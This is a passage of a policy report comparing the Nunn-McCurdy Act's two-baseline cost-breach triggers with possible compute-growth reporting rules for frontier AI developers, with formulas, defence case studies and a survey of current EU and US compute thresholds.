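The reply is much weaker for critical breaches. When Congress added the original baseline in 2006, a programme that was 50 per cent over it needed new cost assessments and a certificate from the Secretary. Since 2009, the same growth has meant a presumption of termination and, in most cases, the loss of milestone approval. Congress attached the Act's heaviest consequences to a test it had introduced mainly to stop the department hiding growth. The Army had to justify keeping Excalibur when the programme was costing over a third less than planned. The later exception for changes in quantity would let such a programme keep its milestone approval, but the Secretary would still have to certify it.

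Heavier consequences also give managers more reason to avoid a breach. The Marine Corps reportedly avoided one by cutting its helicopter order. A rule could avoid much of this by requiring only a report when growth from the original baseline passes the limit, and leaving any heavier consequences until someone has established the cause.

Another option is to measure a cost that does not depend on the size of the order. In 2011, GAO applied the 30 and 50 per cent tests to research and development costs alone. It found that 13 programmes with no breach under the Act would have failed, 9 of them at the critical level. The cost of training an AI model is also a development cost and is not divided by the number of units ordered, so a trigger based on it would not have Excalibur's problem.

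## Can two reference points catch every large increase?

Two baselines limit how much growth anyone can hide by resetting. Growth can still go unreported if the first estimate was inflated, if the work moves to a "new" project, or if the rule doesn't measure what grew. Applying the Nunn-McCurdy Act's percentages to AI would also trigger reports almost all the time. The calculations below are this report's own illustrations, based on the Act's percentages and published growth rates.

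### The two tests as a formula

Let *C* be the latest cost estimate. A two-baseline rule requires a report if

*C* ≥ (1 + *a*) × current baseline, or

*C* ≥ (1 + *b*) × original baseline

For a significant breach of the Act, *a* is 0.15 and *b* is 0.30. For a critical breach, they are 0.25 and 0.50.

With only the current-baseline test, *n* resets, each after growth of slightly less than *a*, could raise the baseline to almost (1 + *a*)^*n* times the original without triggering a report. Ten resets at just under 15 per cent would quadruple the cost. Resets do not affect the original-baseline test, so adding it keeps total unreported growth below *b*.

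Suppose a programme's cost rises in steps of 14 per cent, and officials reset the current baseline after each one.

| Step | Cost (original = 1.00) | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline | Current baseline only | Both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 14% | 14% | no report | no report |
| 2 | 1.30 | 14% | 29.96% | no report | no report |
| 3 | 1.48 | 14% | 48% | no report | significant breach |
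| 4 | 1.69 | 14% | 69% | no report | critical breach |

The second step narrowly avoids a significant breach, since 1.14 × 1.14 is 1.2996. Smaller steps delay the report without allowing more growth. With steps of 5 per cent, the significant breach comes at the sixth step, when the cost is 34 per cent above the original. With steps of 1 per cent, it comes at the twenty-seventh, at 31 per cent.

Some American law still uses one baseline. For major intelligence systems, the U.S. Code defines significant cost growth as an increase in total cost, rather than unit cost, of at least 15 per cent over the current baseline. Unless another provision restricts new baselines, an intelligence system could go through all four steps in the table without reaching that threshold.

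### Jumps and creep

Creep, a series of small increases each followed by a reset, shows up only in a comparison with the original baseline. Comparing with the current baseline is usually the faster way to detect a jump, meaning a single large increase.

Which test requires a report first depends on how far the current baseline is above the original. If a programme has an original baseline of $100 million and a current one of $110 million, the current-baseline test requires a report at $126.5 million, before the original-baseline test does at $130 million. If the current baseline is $120 million, the original-baseline test comes first, still at $130 million, because the current-baseline test does not require a report until $138 million. For significant breaches, the order changes when the current baseline is about 13 per cent above the original (1.30 ÷ 1.15), and for critical breaches when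 it is 20 per cent above.

The current baseline remains useful once a programme has passed the limit set by the original baseline, because only the current one can show that the cost has jumped again. It can also show increases that leave the cost below the original baseline. If a programme cuts its cost from $100 million to $80 million, adopts the lower figure as its current baseline and then needs $95 million, the cost has risen by 19 per cent but is still below the original.

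This could easily happen in AI, where developers sometimes follow a large model with a smaller one. If a developer's first three runs used 2×10^26, 4×10^25 and 1.6×10^26 FLOP, the third would have used four times as much compute as the second but less than the first, so a rule with only an original baseline would miss the increase.

### Growth that escapes both tests

A padded first estimate raises both limits. If a developer expects a project to cost $100 million but records an estimate of $150 million, and the baseline is later reset once, the cost can rise to almost $195 million before anyone has to report a significant breach. If the padding is a fraction *p* of the honest estimate, the growth that can go unreported rises from *b* to (1 + *p*)(1 + *b*) − 1, or from 30 to 95 per cent in this example.

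Defence estimates are kept low because programmes need approval. A company that pays for its own training has less reason to file a low figure, unless a large plan brings duties of its own. For scale-up, the baseline should be the compute of a completed run. A developer would then gain nothing by inflating a forecast, though it could still miscount the compute of the completed run.

Declaring a project new has a more drastic effect. If a developer could restart the programme in the table under another name after the third step, 1.48 would become its original baseline and the earlier growth would no longer count. A rule on scale-up should therefore attach the baseline to the developer, whatever it calls its models.

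Neither baseline helps if the growth is in a different quantity. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes tracking a model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts the next piece of text in a sample it has not seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied with figures for pretraining loss, essentially the logarithm of perplexity, and for scores on Anthropic's internal version of an index of capabilities. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the figures for four OpenAI models were:

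| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A trigger based on loss would have recorded almost no change from GPT-4o to o3, although the capability score rose by 22 points. It would instead have flagged GPT-4.5, which scored lower than o3. Kaplan's explanation is that reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss.

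A compute trigger would miss less of this if it counted the compute used for reinforcement learning. It would still miss gains from better algorithms, and adding a third or fourth compute baseline would not help.

### Defence percentages at AI growth rates

If a quantity multiplies by *g* each year, the time it takes to grow by a fraction *x* is

*t* = ln(1 + *x*) ÷ ln(*g*) years

If compute grows fourfold a year, it rises by 15 per cent in about 37 days and by 50 per cent in about three and a half months. Epoch AI's growth rates for leading language models, updated on 5 November 2026, give similar results. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that cost had risen more slowly, 2.4-fold a year since 2016, for the models that used the most compute. The estimates draw on hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff costs.

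| Quantity | Annual growth | Days to 15% | Days to 25% | Days to 30% | Days to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, leading language models since 2020 | 5× | 32 | 51 | 60 | 92 |
| Compute, AI models since 2010 | 4.4× | 34 | 55 | 65 | 100 |
| Cost, leading language models since 2020 | 3.5× | 41 | 65 | 76 | 118 |
| Cost, most compute-intensive models since 2016 | 2.4× | 58 | 93 | 109 | 169 |

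These rates are uncertain, but the defence percentages would be unworkable even at the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold for the fivefold compute figure, so compute takes between four and a little over five weeks to grow by 15 per cent. Cottier and colleagues give an interval of 2.0 to 2.9 for cost. Even at the bottom of that range, cost grows by 15 per cent in about ten and a half weeks.

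Individual companies' spending is growing at similar rates. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that spending on computing quadruples each year at Anthropic and triples at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals presumably include the computing used to serve customers, so they are only a rough guide to spending on training.

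Training runs grow in jumps, because a developer finishes one model and trains the next some months later. On the fivefold trend, a run is 124 per cent larger than one six months earlier and 400 per cent larger than one a year earlier. Every new flagship model on that trend would therefore be a critical breach under both tests.

A developer could breach the compute limits without spending more. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. A company that spent last year's budget on this year's chips could get about 49 per cent more compute, nearly twice the Act's 25 per cent limit for growth over the current baseline. The Act's adjustment for general inflation would not correct for this.

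The defence percentages make more sense for overruns, because a single planned run has no reason to grow at the industry's rate. If a developer tells a regulator that a run will take 10^26 FLOP and it takes 1.2×10^26, the regulator may reasonably ask why. Even in defence, the limit depended on the kind of work. In 1987 Congress set it at 15 per cent over a programme's baseline for a development stage and 5 per cent for a production stage, according to the U.S. Code.

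Suppose a rule for scale-up requires a report when compute reaches three times the current baseline or ten times the original. A developer that doubles its compute with each run, and resets the baseline each time, never meets the threefold test. Its fourth doubling brings compute to 16 times the original, which requires a report. As in the Act, the first test catches sudden increases and the second catches gradual ones that add up, though the thresholds here are larger.

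The right multiple depends on how often developers train. If compute grows fivefold a year, as on the current trend, each run uses about 2.2 times as much as one six months earlier, which is below the threefold limit. Annual runs would exceed the limit every time. A developer could therefore avoid reporting by training more often, without slowing its annual growth in compute.

The trend will probably change as well. Epoch AI finds that the length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4-fold each year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical, and that the largest will reach this length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4), unless developers compensated, perhaps by using more chips.

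The supply of chips is also limited. Epoch AI expects that the leading laboratories may take a much larger share of the world's AI computing within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on total production. The combined computing power of chips sold each quarter is now growing 2.5-fold a year. If training compute slowed to that rate, a sixfold annual limit, which is slightly above today's trend, would miss a developer growing fivefold, twice the normal rate. An agency would need to review the multiples regularly, and to publish its reasons because it could also use a review to loosen the rule.

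### When the original-baseline test stops informing

Once a developer's compute passes the limit set from the original baseline, every later run of the same size or larger also exceeds it. A developer that starts at 10^25 FLOP and doubles its compute every six months passes a tenfold limit after two years, and then has to report every run. The reports would still contain useful numbers, such as growth of 32 or 64 times the original, but officials could no longer take a report as a sign that something unusual had happened. Requiring developers to state the compute of every large run would provide the same information more simply.

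This problem is less severe in weapons programmes, because their unit costs rarely increase many times over. In AI, it would arise within a few training runs of any plausible starting point.

The table compares three possible repairs for this developer, whose training compute grows fourfold a year. The unrepaired rule and the renewed baseline both use a tenfold limit. The ladder has tenfold steps starting at 10^25 FLOP, and the rolling limit is sixfold over 12 months.

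| Month | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Original baseline never changes | New original baseline after each report | Ladder | Rolling limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | sets baseline | sets baseline | report | no report |
| 6 | 2 | no report | no report | no report | no report |
| 12 | 4 | no report | no report | no report | no report |
| 18 | 8 | no report | no report | no report | no report |
| 24 | 16 | report | report | report | no report |
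| 30 | 32 | report | no report | no report | no report |
| 36 | 64 | report | no report | no report | no report |
| 42 | 128 | report | no report | report | no report |
| 48 | 256 | report | report | no report | no report |

Any of these designs can produce a false alarm, from either ordinary growth or measurement error. If developers can measure compute to within 10 per cent, two identical runs can appear to differ by as much as 22 per cent (1.1 ÷ 0.9), which is enough to breach a 15 per cent limit. If the error is 20 per cent either way, the apparent difference can reach 50 per cent. Two identical runs could appear to differ threefold only if the error reached 50 per cent either way, which is a further reason to use multiples for AI.

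### A new original baseline after each report

The simplest fix is to replace the original baseline with each reported run. The developer in the table would then report at 16 times its first run, and not again until it reached 160 times that run. This fix resembles the Act's exception after a critical breach.

Every reset requires a report, so unreported growth always stays below the limit. But readers who see only the latest comparison can miss the longer history, a problem GAO warned about in 2005 when it discussed relying on the most recent baseline. The 2006 transition clause had this effect for the F-22A fighter, which Air & Space Forces Magazine lists among the programmes more than 50 per cent over their original baselines but not in breach.

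Each report should therefore show the first baseline as well as the latest. The U.S. Code already requires cost-growth reports on highly classified weapons programmes to list each milestone date under the original baseline, the current baseline and the current estimate. An AI report could list training compute in FLOP the same way.

The new baseline should be the compute of the completed run, even if the developer reported its plan earlier. Otherwise a developer could report a plan to use 50 times the compute of its first run, train something much smaller, and not have to report again until a run reached 500 times the compute of the first.

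False alarms are fairly rare under this design, because steady growth produces one report for each increase of tenfold or more. Consistent errors cancel out, so a developer that always leaves out a fifth of its compute will record the same growth as one that counts everything. But changing the method of measurement can distort the recorded growth. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's models. If a regulator used an outside estimate of twice the true figure as the baseline, and the developer later filed an accurate number, a real fourfold increase would look like a doubling. The error would last until the next report replaced the baseline.

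### A ladder of fixed steps

A ladder sets reporting steps at *B*, *kB*, *k*²*B* and so on, and a developer reports when it first reaches a step. If *B* is 10^25 FLOP and *k* is 10, the first three steps are 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. A developer on the fivefold trend would reach a new step about every 17 months, or about every eight months with threefold steps.

If every developer has the same ladder, none has its own baseline to inflate or reset. The ladder also covers newcomers, since a company whose first model takes 10^27 FLOP to train reaches three steps at once. This makes the ladder a set of fixed thresholds, except that a developer reports only when it reaches a higher step than before.

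That difference would matter more as large models became common. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with scenarios for 2030 ranging from 61 to 528. It concluded that a regulator would have to handle many models or raise the threshold over time. The projection for 2027 may prove too high if other companies, like Anthropic, have used less compute than outsiders thought. With a ladder, a company's tenth model between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP would trigger no new report, and reaching a higher step would remain rare for some time.

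OpenAI's perplexity proposal is also a ladder, but its steps would be limits on development. Developers would agree not to go beyond the first limit until they had met a specified safety milestone, and would then set "successive limits". Choosing the steps would be harder than with compute. OpenAI acknowledges that perplexity has an unknown floor, and that as models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Evenly spaced steps would therefore allow larger and larger gains between limits.

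A ladder's main weakness is that it can miss a large increase. A developer that goes from 1.2×10^26 to 9×10^26 FLOP has grown 7.5-fold without reaching a new tenfold step. Another developer that goes from 9.9×10^25 to 1.01×10^26 has grown by only 2 per cent but must report. Smaller steps reduce the size of the increases that can go unreported, but produce more reports of ordinary growth.

Measurement errors matter only near a step. If run sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and the error is up to 10 per cent either way, the result could be wrong for about 9 per cent of runs on a tenfold ladder and 18 per cent on a threefold one. Consistent errors do not cancel out here, so a developer that always leaves out a fifth of its compute will report each step late, when its true compute is 25 per cent above the step. A developer can also deliberately stop just below a step, as it can with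 any fixed limit.

### A limit on growth within a rolling period

A rolling limit compares a new run with the largest one the developer had completed at least 12 months earlier. With a sixfold limit, a developer on the fivefold trend would normally have nothing to report, but a developer whose largest run grew eightfold in a year would have to report the increase.

The developer cannot choose when the comparison changes, and it cannot avoid a report by splitting a large increase into small ones. Ten runs in a year, each 20 per cent larger than the last, amount to 6.2-fold growth and require a report. But the comparison must use a rolling period. If the rule compared each run with the largest of the previous calendar year, as the Senate's draft rule for contractors does with prices, a developer could grow fivefold in December and fivefold again in January. Its compute would rise 25-fold within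 weeks without either increase reaching the limit.

A rolling limit fails to catch creep because it limits the speed of growth but not size. The developer in the table never reports, although its last run is 256 times the size of its first. Compute could grow 5.9-fold a year, or about 205-fold in three years, without a report. This is the same problem as with one baseline, except that the baseline now resets automatically each year.

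Irregular schedules cause false alarms. If a developer on the fivefold trend trains every eight months, its third run comes 16 months after its first. The second run is too recent to serve as the comparison, so the rule measures growth from the first and finds an 8.5-fold increase, well above the limit. Converting growth to an annual rate solves this by giving the correct figure of fivefold. The 12-month minimum should stay, because a run 20 per cent larger than one three weeks before would otherwise count as growth of more than twentyfold a year.

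A rolling limit close to the trend is also sensitive to random errors. If each measurement can be wrong by 10 per cent, true growth of fivefold can appear as 6.1-fold and trigger a false report, while growth of sevenfold can appear as 5.7-fold and go unreported. Errors that affect every measurement by the same percentage cancel out, as they do with a renewed baseline.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a different way to slow the pace. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his outline for legislation, published on 30 November 2026, includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. With that wait, one model could help build the next at most four to six times a year, but each successor could still be any amount larger, so the wait could not replace a rule on growth.

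### Combining the repairs

A ladder and a rolling limit make up for each other's main weakness. The ladder tracks how large a developer's models have become, and the rolling limit catches jumps between the ladder's steps. If the developer that went from 1.2×10^26 to 9×10^26 FLOP did so within a year, it would have to report under the sixfold rolling limit even though it reached no new step. The developer in the table would report when it reached 10^25 FLOP and twice more in four years.

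The ladder serves the same purpose as the original baseline in the Nunn-McCurdy Act, and the rolling limit serves the same purpose as the current baseline. Neither depends on a figure that the developer can ask officials to replace. The rolling limit still needs an accurate record of earlier runs, which a company could leave behind by splitting in two or moving its work to a new subsidiary. A regulator would need to require the successor to keep that record.

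## Have growth triggers worked where they have been tried?

The Nunn-McCurdy Act has been better at informing Congress of cost growth than at informing it early, and there is little evidence that it has reduced costs. The number of breaches is the easiest figure to find, but it is a poor guide to any of these three tests of success, because it would fall whether the Act led managers to control costs or to hide them better.

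### What Congress learned

*DOD Cost Overruns* (Sullivan 2011), GAO testimony to a Senate subcommittee, counted 74 breaches by 47 programmes between 1997 and 2009. The later figures in the table come from the Congressional Research Service, which used the Defense Department's lists.

| Period | Critical | Significant | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009 | 39 | 35 | 74 | 5.7 |
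| 2007–2010 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 2011–2015 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 2012–2021 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 2.4 |

The two middle rows add up to the 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, 24 of them critical and 13 significant. The other periods overlap with these, so adding all the totals would count some breaches twice. If the department counted the same way throughout, 16 of the 24 breaches in the last row fell between 2016 and 2021, which is still fewer than three a year.

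The number of breaches in a year sometimes has little to do with how well managers controlled costs. The department reported no breaches in 2000 and 11 in 2001, when a new administration began funding several programmes at higher, independently estimated costs. It reported 17 in 2005, as the test against the original baseline was introduced. The only breach in 2012, by a rocket-launch programme, occurred because Congress had just reclassified the programme as a major one.

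The reports also vary in how much they explain. The Congressional Research Service found that some reports filed between 2012 and 2022 give technical reasons for a breach, while others say only that the programme breached because its costs grew. Sometimes the department got the level of a breach wrong. In September 2010 it reported a significant breach by a programme to destroy chemical weapons. Ashton Carter, then the department's head of acquisition, asked its cost assessment office to review the breach, and the office found that it was critical.

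The list of programmes that breached between 2007 and 2015 allows a rough check on whether an early report leads to a recovery. The 37 breaches came from 31 programmes, because six programmes breached twice. Five of those six went from a significant breach to a critical one within four years, including the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, which took about a year. So 5 of the 13 significant breaches were followed by a critical breach in the same programme. Congress had a warning in each of those cases, but the warning did not prevent the second breach. The other eight programmes stayed below the critical level until at least 2015, but the list cannot show whether reporting contributed to that.

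### Growth that stayed out of the reports

Besides resetting the baseline, officials could keep growth from Congress by leaving items out of unit cost. In April 2005 the Air Force reported that the procurement unit cost of its Global Hawk drone had risen 18 per cent. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2005) put the increase at 31 per cent. The Air Force had left out $400.6 million of equipment and upgrades, including ten signals-intelligence sensors that were in the 2002 baseline. Officials had decided to fit these sensors after production, and had moved their cost to an account for modifying finished aircraft. By long-standing practice, the Defense Department did not count modifications towards unit cost.

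| Version (51 aircraft, 2000 dollars) | Procurement cost | Unit cost | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, December 2002 | $2,905 million | $57.0 million | – |
| Air Force report | $3,416 million | $67.0 million | 18% |
| With the items the department conceded | about $3,560 million | about $69.8 million | 22.5% |
| With all the omitted costs | $3,817 million | $74.8 million | 31% |

The department agreed to count the cost of the ten sensors and one radar sensor, but argued that the other items would improve Global Hawk beyond its original specification. One disputed item, $108 million for communicating with ground forces, would have raised the department's figure to about 26 per cent, past the 25 per cent threshold at which the Secretary of Defense had to certify the programme. A second baseline would not have settled the argument, because the two sides disagreed about which costs to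 count. Global Hawk did have a critical breach in April 2006, so Congress received the more serious notice about a year late.

The Ford-class aircraft carriers show how an average can hide cost growth on individual ships. The cost of the first two ships grew by 22.9 and 24.0 per cent without causing a breach. The Congressional Research Service gives an average cost of more than $11.5 billion per carrier, so that growth comes to roughly $2 billion per ship. The Service suggested that Congress could make each carrier a separate subprogramme for reporting.

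The Marine Corps reportedly cut its order for the AH-1Z attack helicopter to avoid a critical breach. In one respect this is worse than a misleading report, because the trigger affected how many helicopters the Marines would get. It may not be an isolated case, since Sullivan noted that, in GAO's experience, programmes often reduce quantities in response to overruns.

Some expensive work is outside the Act. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 23 large programmes on the rapid prototyping and fielding pathway, on which the department plans to spend at least $49 billion. A programme that later moves to the ordinary pathway gets its first baseline only then. Two that had moved, a new engine for the B-52 bomber and a radar for tracking objects in deep space, had no official cost estimate yet, and any growth before they have one will not count towards the trigger. GAO does not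 suggest that managers choose this pathway to escape the Act.

### How late the warning comes

Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say that more than 300 days can pass between when a manager first correctly suspects a critical breach and when the Secretary certifies the programme, longer than the 285 days the formal procedure allows. The process often spans two annual budgets, so Congress may already have funded the programme for another year before it can respond.

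A longer delay comes before the procedure starts. Most cost growth has occurred during development, but 20 of the 37 breaches between 2007 and 2015 came after the programme had entered production. Cuts to the number of units ordered explain some of these breaches. In others, growth that began in development presumably took years to reach 15 or 25 per cent. Sullivan found that nearly 40 per cent of the 1997–2009 breaches came after the decision to produce the weapon, and said that this limited the Act's effect because managers had fewer options for restructuring by then.

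In 2006, Gary Payton, an Air Force official in charge of space programmes, described how programmes usually come to breach the cost threshold. Officials underestimate the cost, so the budget is too small and companies bid below it. The government then keeps changing the scope, schedule and funding. Five to ten years later, everyone recognises that the real cost is a multiple of the bid, and the programme breaches. An Army communications network followed part of this pattern. Its first estimates wrongly assumed that the Army could buy radio technology off the shelf, and they understated development costs by at least $1.3 billion, or nearly 160 per cent.

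If Payton is right, shortening the paperwork would help only a little, because Congress would hear of a breach some months sooner but still years after the estimate that caused it. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, tried to act earlier by reviewing the causes of growth before a programme reached even the significant level. Sullivan thought this had merit.

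### How often a breach ends a programme

The number of cancellations depends on whether one counts only the programmes the department refused to certify or all those it ended after a critical breach. Between 1997 and 2009 the department refused certification to only two programmes after a critical breach: a Navy missile-defence system in 2001 and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008. It also ended at least five others that had critical breaches, including the Comanche helicopter. Congress introduced the presumption of termination in 2009. The Congressional Research Service counts two programmes that ended after a critical breach between then and 2016: the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a family of vehicle radios.

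Of the 23 programmes with critical breaches on the 2007–2015 list, three (the two helicopters and the radios) ended as a result or soon afterwards. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from the campaign group Project On Government Oversight, puts the figure at four programmes out of 37. But 37 is the number of breaches, and the four appear to include the Navy system cancelled in 2001. The correct proportion is slightly higher, about one in eight, which hardly weakens the group's point that a breach rarely leads to cancellation.

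The Act may be working even if few programmes are cancelled, because some weapons are worth buying at the higher price and a careful review ought to keep them. The department also ends programmes for other reasons. GAO attributes three recent cases to development problems that dragged on for years: the Army terminated the M-10 Booker armoured vehicle, the Navy cut the Constellation frigate from 20 ships to two, and the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a GPS control system after 13 years and more than $7 billion.

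### The Sentinel missile

The most important recent test is Sentinel, the nuclear missile the Air Force is buying to replace the Minuteman III, along with its silos and launch centres across the Great Plains. The Defense Department approved full development in September 2020, at an expected cost of about $77.7 billion. By January 2024, when a critical breach was declared, the expected cost had risen to about $160 billion, mainly because of construction, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026).

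In July 2024 the department certified Sentinel as essential and ordered a restructuring, which it expected to bring the cost to $140.9 billion. That is 81 per cent above the first figure but 12 per cent below what the programme had been on course to cost. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) says that a new development approval should come by the end of 2026, replacing the one the department withdrew. If it does, Sentinel will have gone almost two and a half years without an approved baseline.

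The design has kept changing during that time. Defense Daily's *Town Halls for USAF LGM-35A Sentinel to Restart This Month* reports that the restructured programme now includes entirely new silos. Several parts of the missile also had problems in ground tests. In July 2026 GAO said it was unclear whether the 2024 review's cost estimates were reliable, and that they would keep changing until the designs were more mature. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reports that the new figures are not ready. Any growth since the review will probably become part of the next baseline and so never count as growth over it.

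The breach did have practical effects. It gave the Air Force a chance to correct faults in its design tools, performance requirements and launch facilities, according to GAO findings reported by Military Times. The programme also changed its test plan so that the first five flights, starting in 2027, will launch from an above-ground pad, which will let engineers learn how the missile performs before a silo is ready. These changes are sensible, but they came more than three years after full development began, and software is still a serious risk. Programme officials say the amount of code written has hardly changed since late 2024 because the team turned to working out its requirements first.

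The Grey Wolf helicopter program also continued after its critical breach in 2024. It had completed operational testing by early 2026, but the date it was due to be ready for use had slipped by at least 14 months.

### Did costs fall?

The University of Maryland study by Gansler and colleagues found no sign that the Act had significantly improved results between 1982 and 2006. They blamed the reset loophole more than anything else. They quoted a GAO estimate that the costs of the major programmes of 2007 had grown by an average of 26 per cent over their first estimates, or $295 billion in total.

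Soon after the 2006 change, 40 of 85 programmes had grown enough to breach the threshold, although the transition clause excused many of them. Another 16 reached that level between 2006 and 2007. The study concludes that the change made growth since the first baseline more visible, but that it was too soon to judge the long-term effect on costs.

The study could not have shown such an effect in any case. The amendment changed the definition of a breach, so counts before and after it are not comparable. The study appeared only four years after the amendment, when many programmes were unfinished, and Congress had altered the Act again in 2009. It also had no comparison group. A better test would compare programmes just above the Act's size limit with similar ones just below it, but the department's standard cost reports leave out the smaller programmes.

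The authors looked for features that programmes with breaches had in common. They used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a pattern in a small table of counts would be by chance alone. Programmes worth more than $7.95 billion were much more likely to breach, and those worth less than $3.5 billion rarely did. Breaches were also more common where the department's reports attributed the growth to poor initial estimates. Neither result identifies a cause. Large programmes may breach because they attempt harder technology or because they last longer. The authors concluded that the department's data were no use for finding the root causes of cost growth.

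The fall in breaches after 2010 looks more encouraging, but it has too many possible explanations to show that the Act worked, and few analysts credit the Act itself. The Congressional Research Service lists tighter budgets, better estimates, fewer new programmes, the cancellation of troubled ones, a better-trained workforce and unusually stable senior leadership in the acquisition office. Fewer new programmes would reduce the number of breaches even if managers were no better at their jobs. Congress also toughened the penalties in 2009, which could have encouraged either better management or more avoidance.

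A count of breaches also gives a small programme the same weight as a huge one. Bertuca (2025), in *GAO tallies nearly $50B in Pentagon weapons cost growth, increased delays*, reports that Sentinel accounted for 73 per cent of the cost growth in the Pentagon's major programmes in one year, which is about $36 billion from a single breach.

Costs are still rising. In its 2026 assessment, GAO found that estimated costs had risen since the previous year for 46 of 72 major programmes, by $122 billion in total, and fallen for 16, by $47 billion in total. Part of the increase reflects larger orders, including more aircraft carriers, rather than overruns.

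### Similar rules elsewhere

Congress has copied the Act for spy satellites and other major intelligence systems. These systems already had a 15 per cent limit, and the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2010 added a second limit of 25 per cent. Its drafters said they meant the higher limit to mirror the defence law. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well these limits have worked, presumably because most of the reports are secret.

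In October 2015 the House of Representatives passed a bill to apply a similar rule to the Department of Homeland Security. The bill's triggers were cost growth of 15 and 20 per cent, or delays of 180 and 365 days. A limit on delay is useful because a programme often falls behind schedule before anyone revises its cost. Sullivan found schedule problems cited as a factor in the defence reports for 44 of the 74 breaches, second only to engineering and design.

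Congress has also abandoned a trigger. The Defense Department used to report critical growth in the cost of operating and supporting its weapons, which is the larger part of their total cost and is not covered by the Nunn-McCurdy Act. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 removed the requirement to include that information in the department's annual reviews, according to GAO. Congress will now get less information about these costs.

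### Does exposure change behaviour?

Critics say that the Act does little more than inform. POGO calls it a "simple box-checking exercise", because the Secretary of Defense can certify almost any programme as essential and Congress has no vote. Gansler and colleagues cite the Space-Based Infrared System, a constellation of missile-warning satellites, as a programme that the threat of a breach did not improve. It began with immature technology and optimistic assumptions about software, and had breached four times by 2011.

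The Virginia-class submarine programme, their other case study, also had high cost growth, but its managers found substantial savings. The authors present this as an example of what a programme can do to avoid a breach. The restructuring of Sentinel and the Joint Staff's early reviews are further signs that officials take the thresholds seriously.

This evidence suggests that exposure changes behaviour, but not always for the better. Managers of the submarine and of the AH-1Z both wanted to stay below a limit. The submarine's managers made it cheaper to build, while the AH-1Z's managers bought 47 fewer helicopters. Either response can keep a programme out of the count of breaches, so a regulator would have to look at what each programme did.

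POGO wants to require congressional approval for any programme to continue after a critical breach, or at least after a certain number of them. This would make it much harder to treat certification as a formality. It would also give managers more reason to avoid a breach, and one who would cut an order almost in half to avoid certification might go further to avoid a congressional vote.

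## Do AI rules today use fixed limits or growth from a baseline?

AI laws use fixed limits. A developer takes on duties once a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP in the European Union or 10^26 FLOP in three American states. If its next model is ten times larger, the same duties apply. The closest things to a growth trigger are a European guideline on modified models, loosely worded rules about "substantial" changes, and promises that three AI companies made in 2023 and 2024 to repeat their safety tests after a certain amount of growth.

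### The fixed limits

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of learning that the model will reach it. Developers plan their compute before training, so the notice can arrive while training is under way. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute if it considers the model risky. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

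The American limit is ten times higher. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties fall on developers whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two figures.

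| Rule | Limit | Main reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | notice to the Commission within two weeks; serious incidents | duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | public report at each release; safety incidents within 15 days | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | same as California | safety incidents within 72 hours | takes effect in January 2027 |
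| Illinois SB 315 | same as California | public report at each release; safety incidents within 72 hours; yearly filing by large developers | enacted; yearly filing starts in January 2027, outside audits in January 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | training plans and safety test results | revoked in January 2025 |

According to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, these laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in one of the three states that passed them, which in effect means every major developer in the world.

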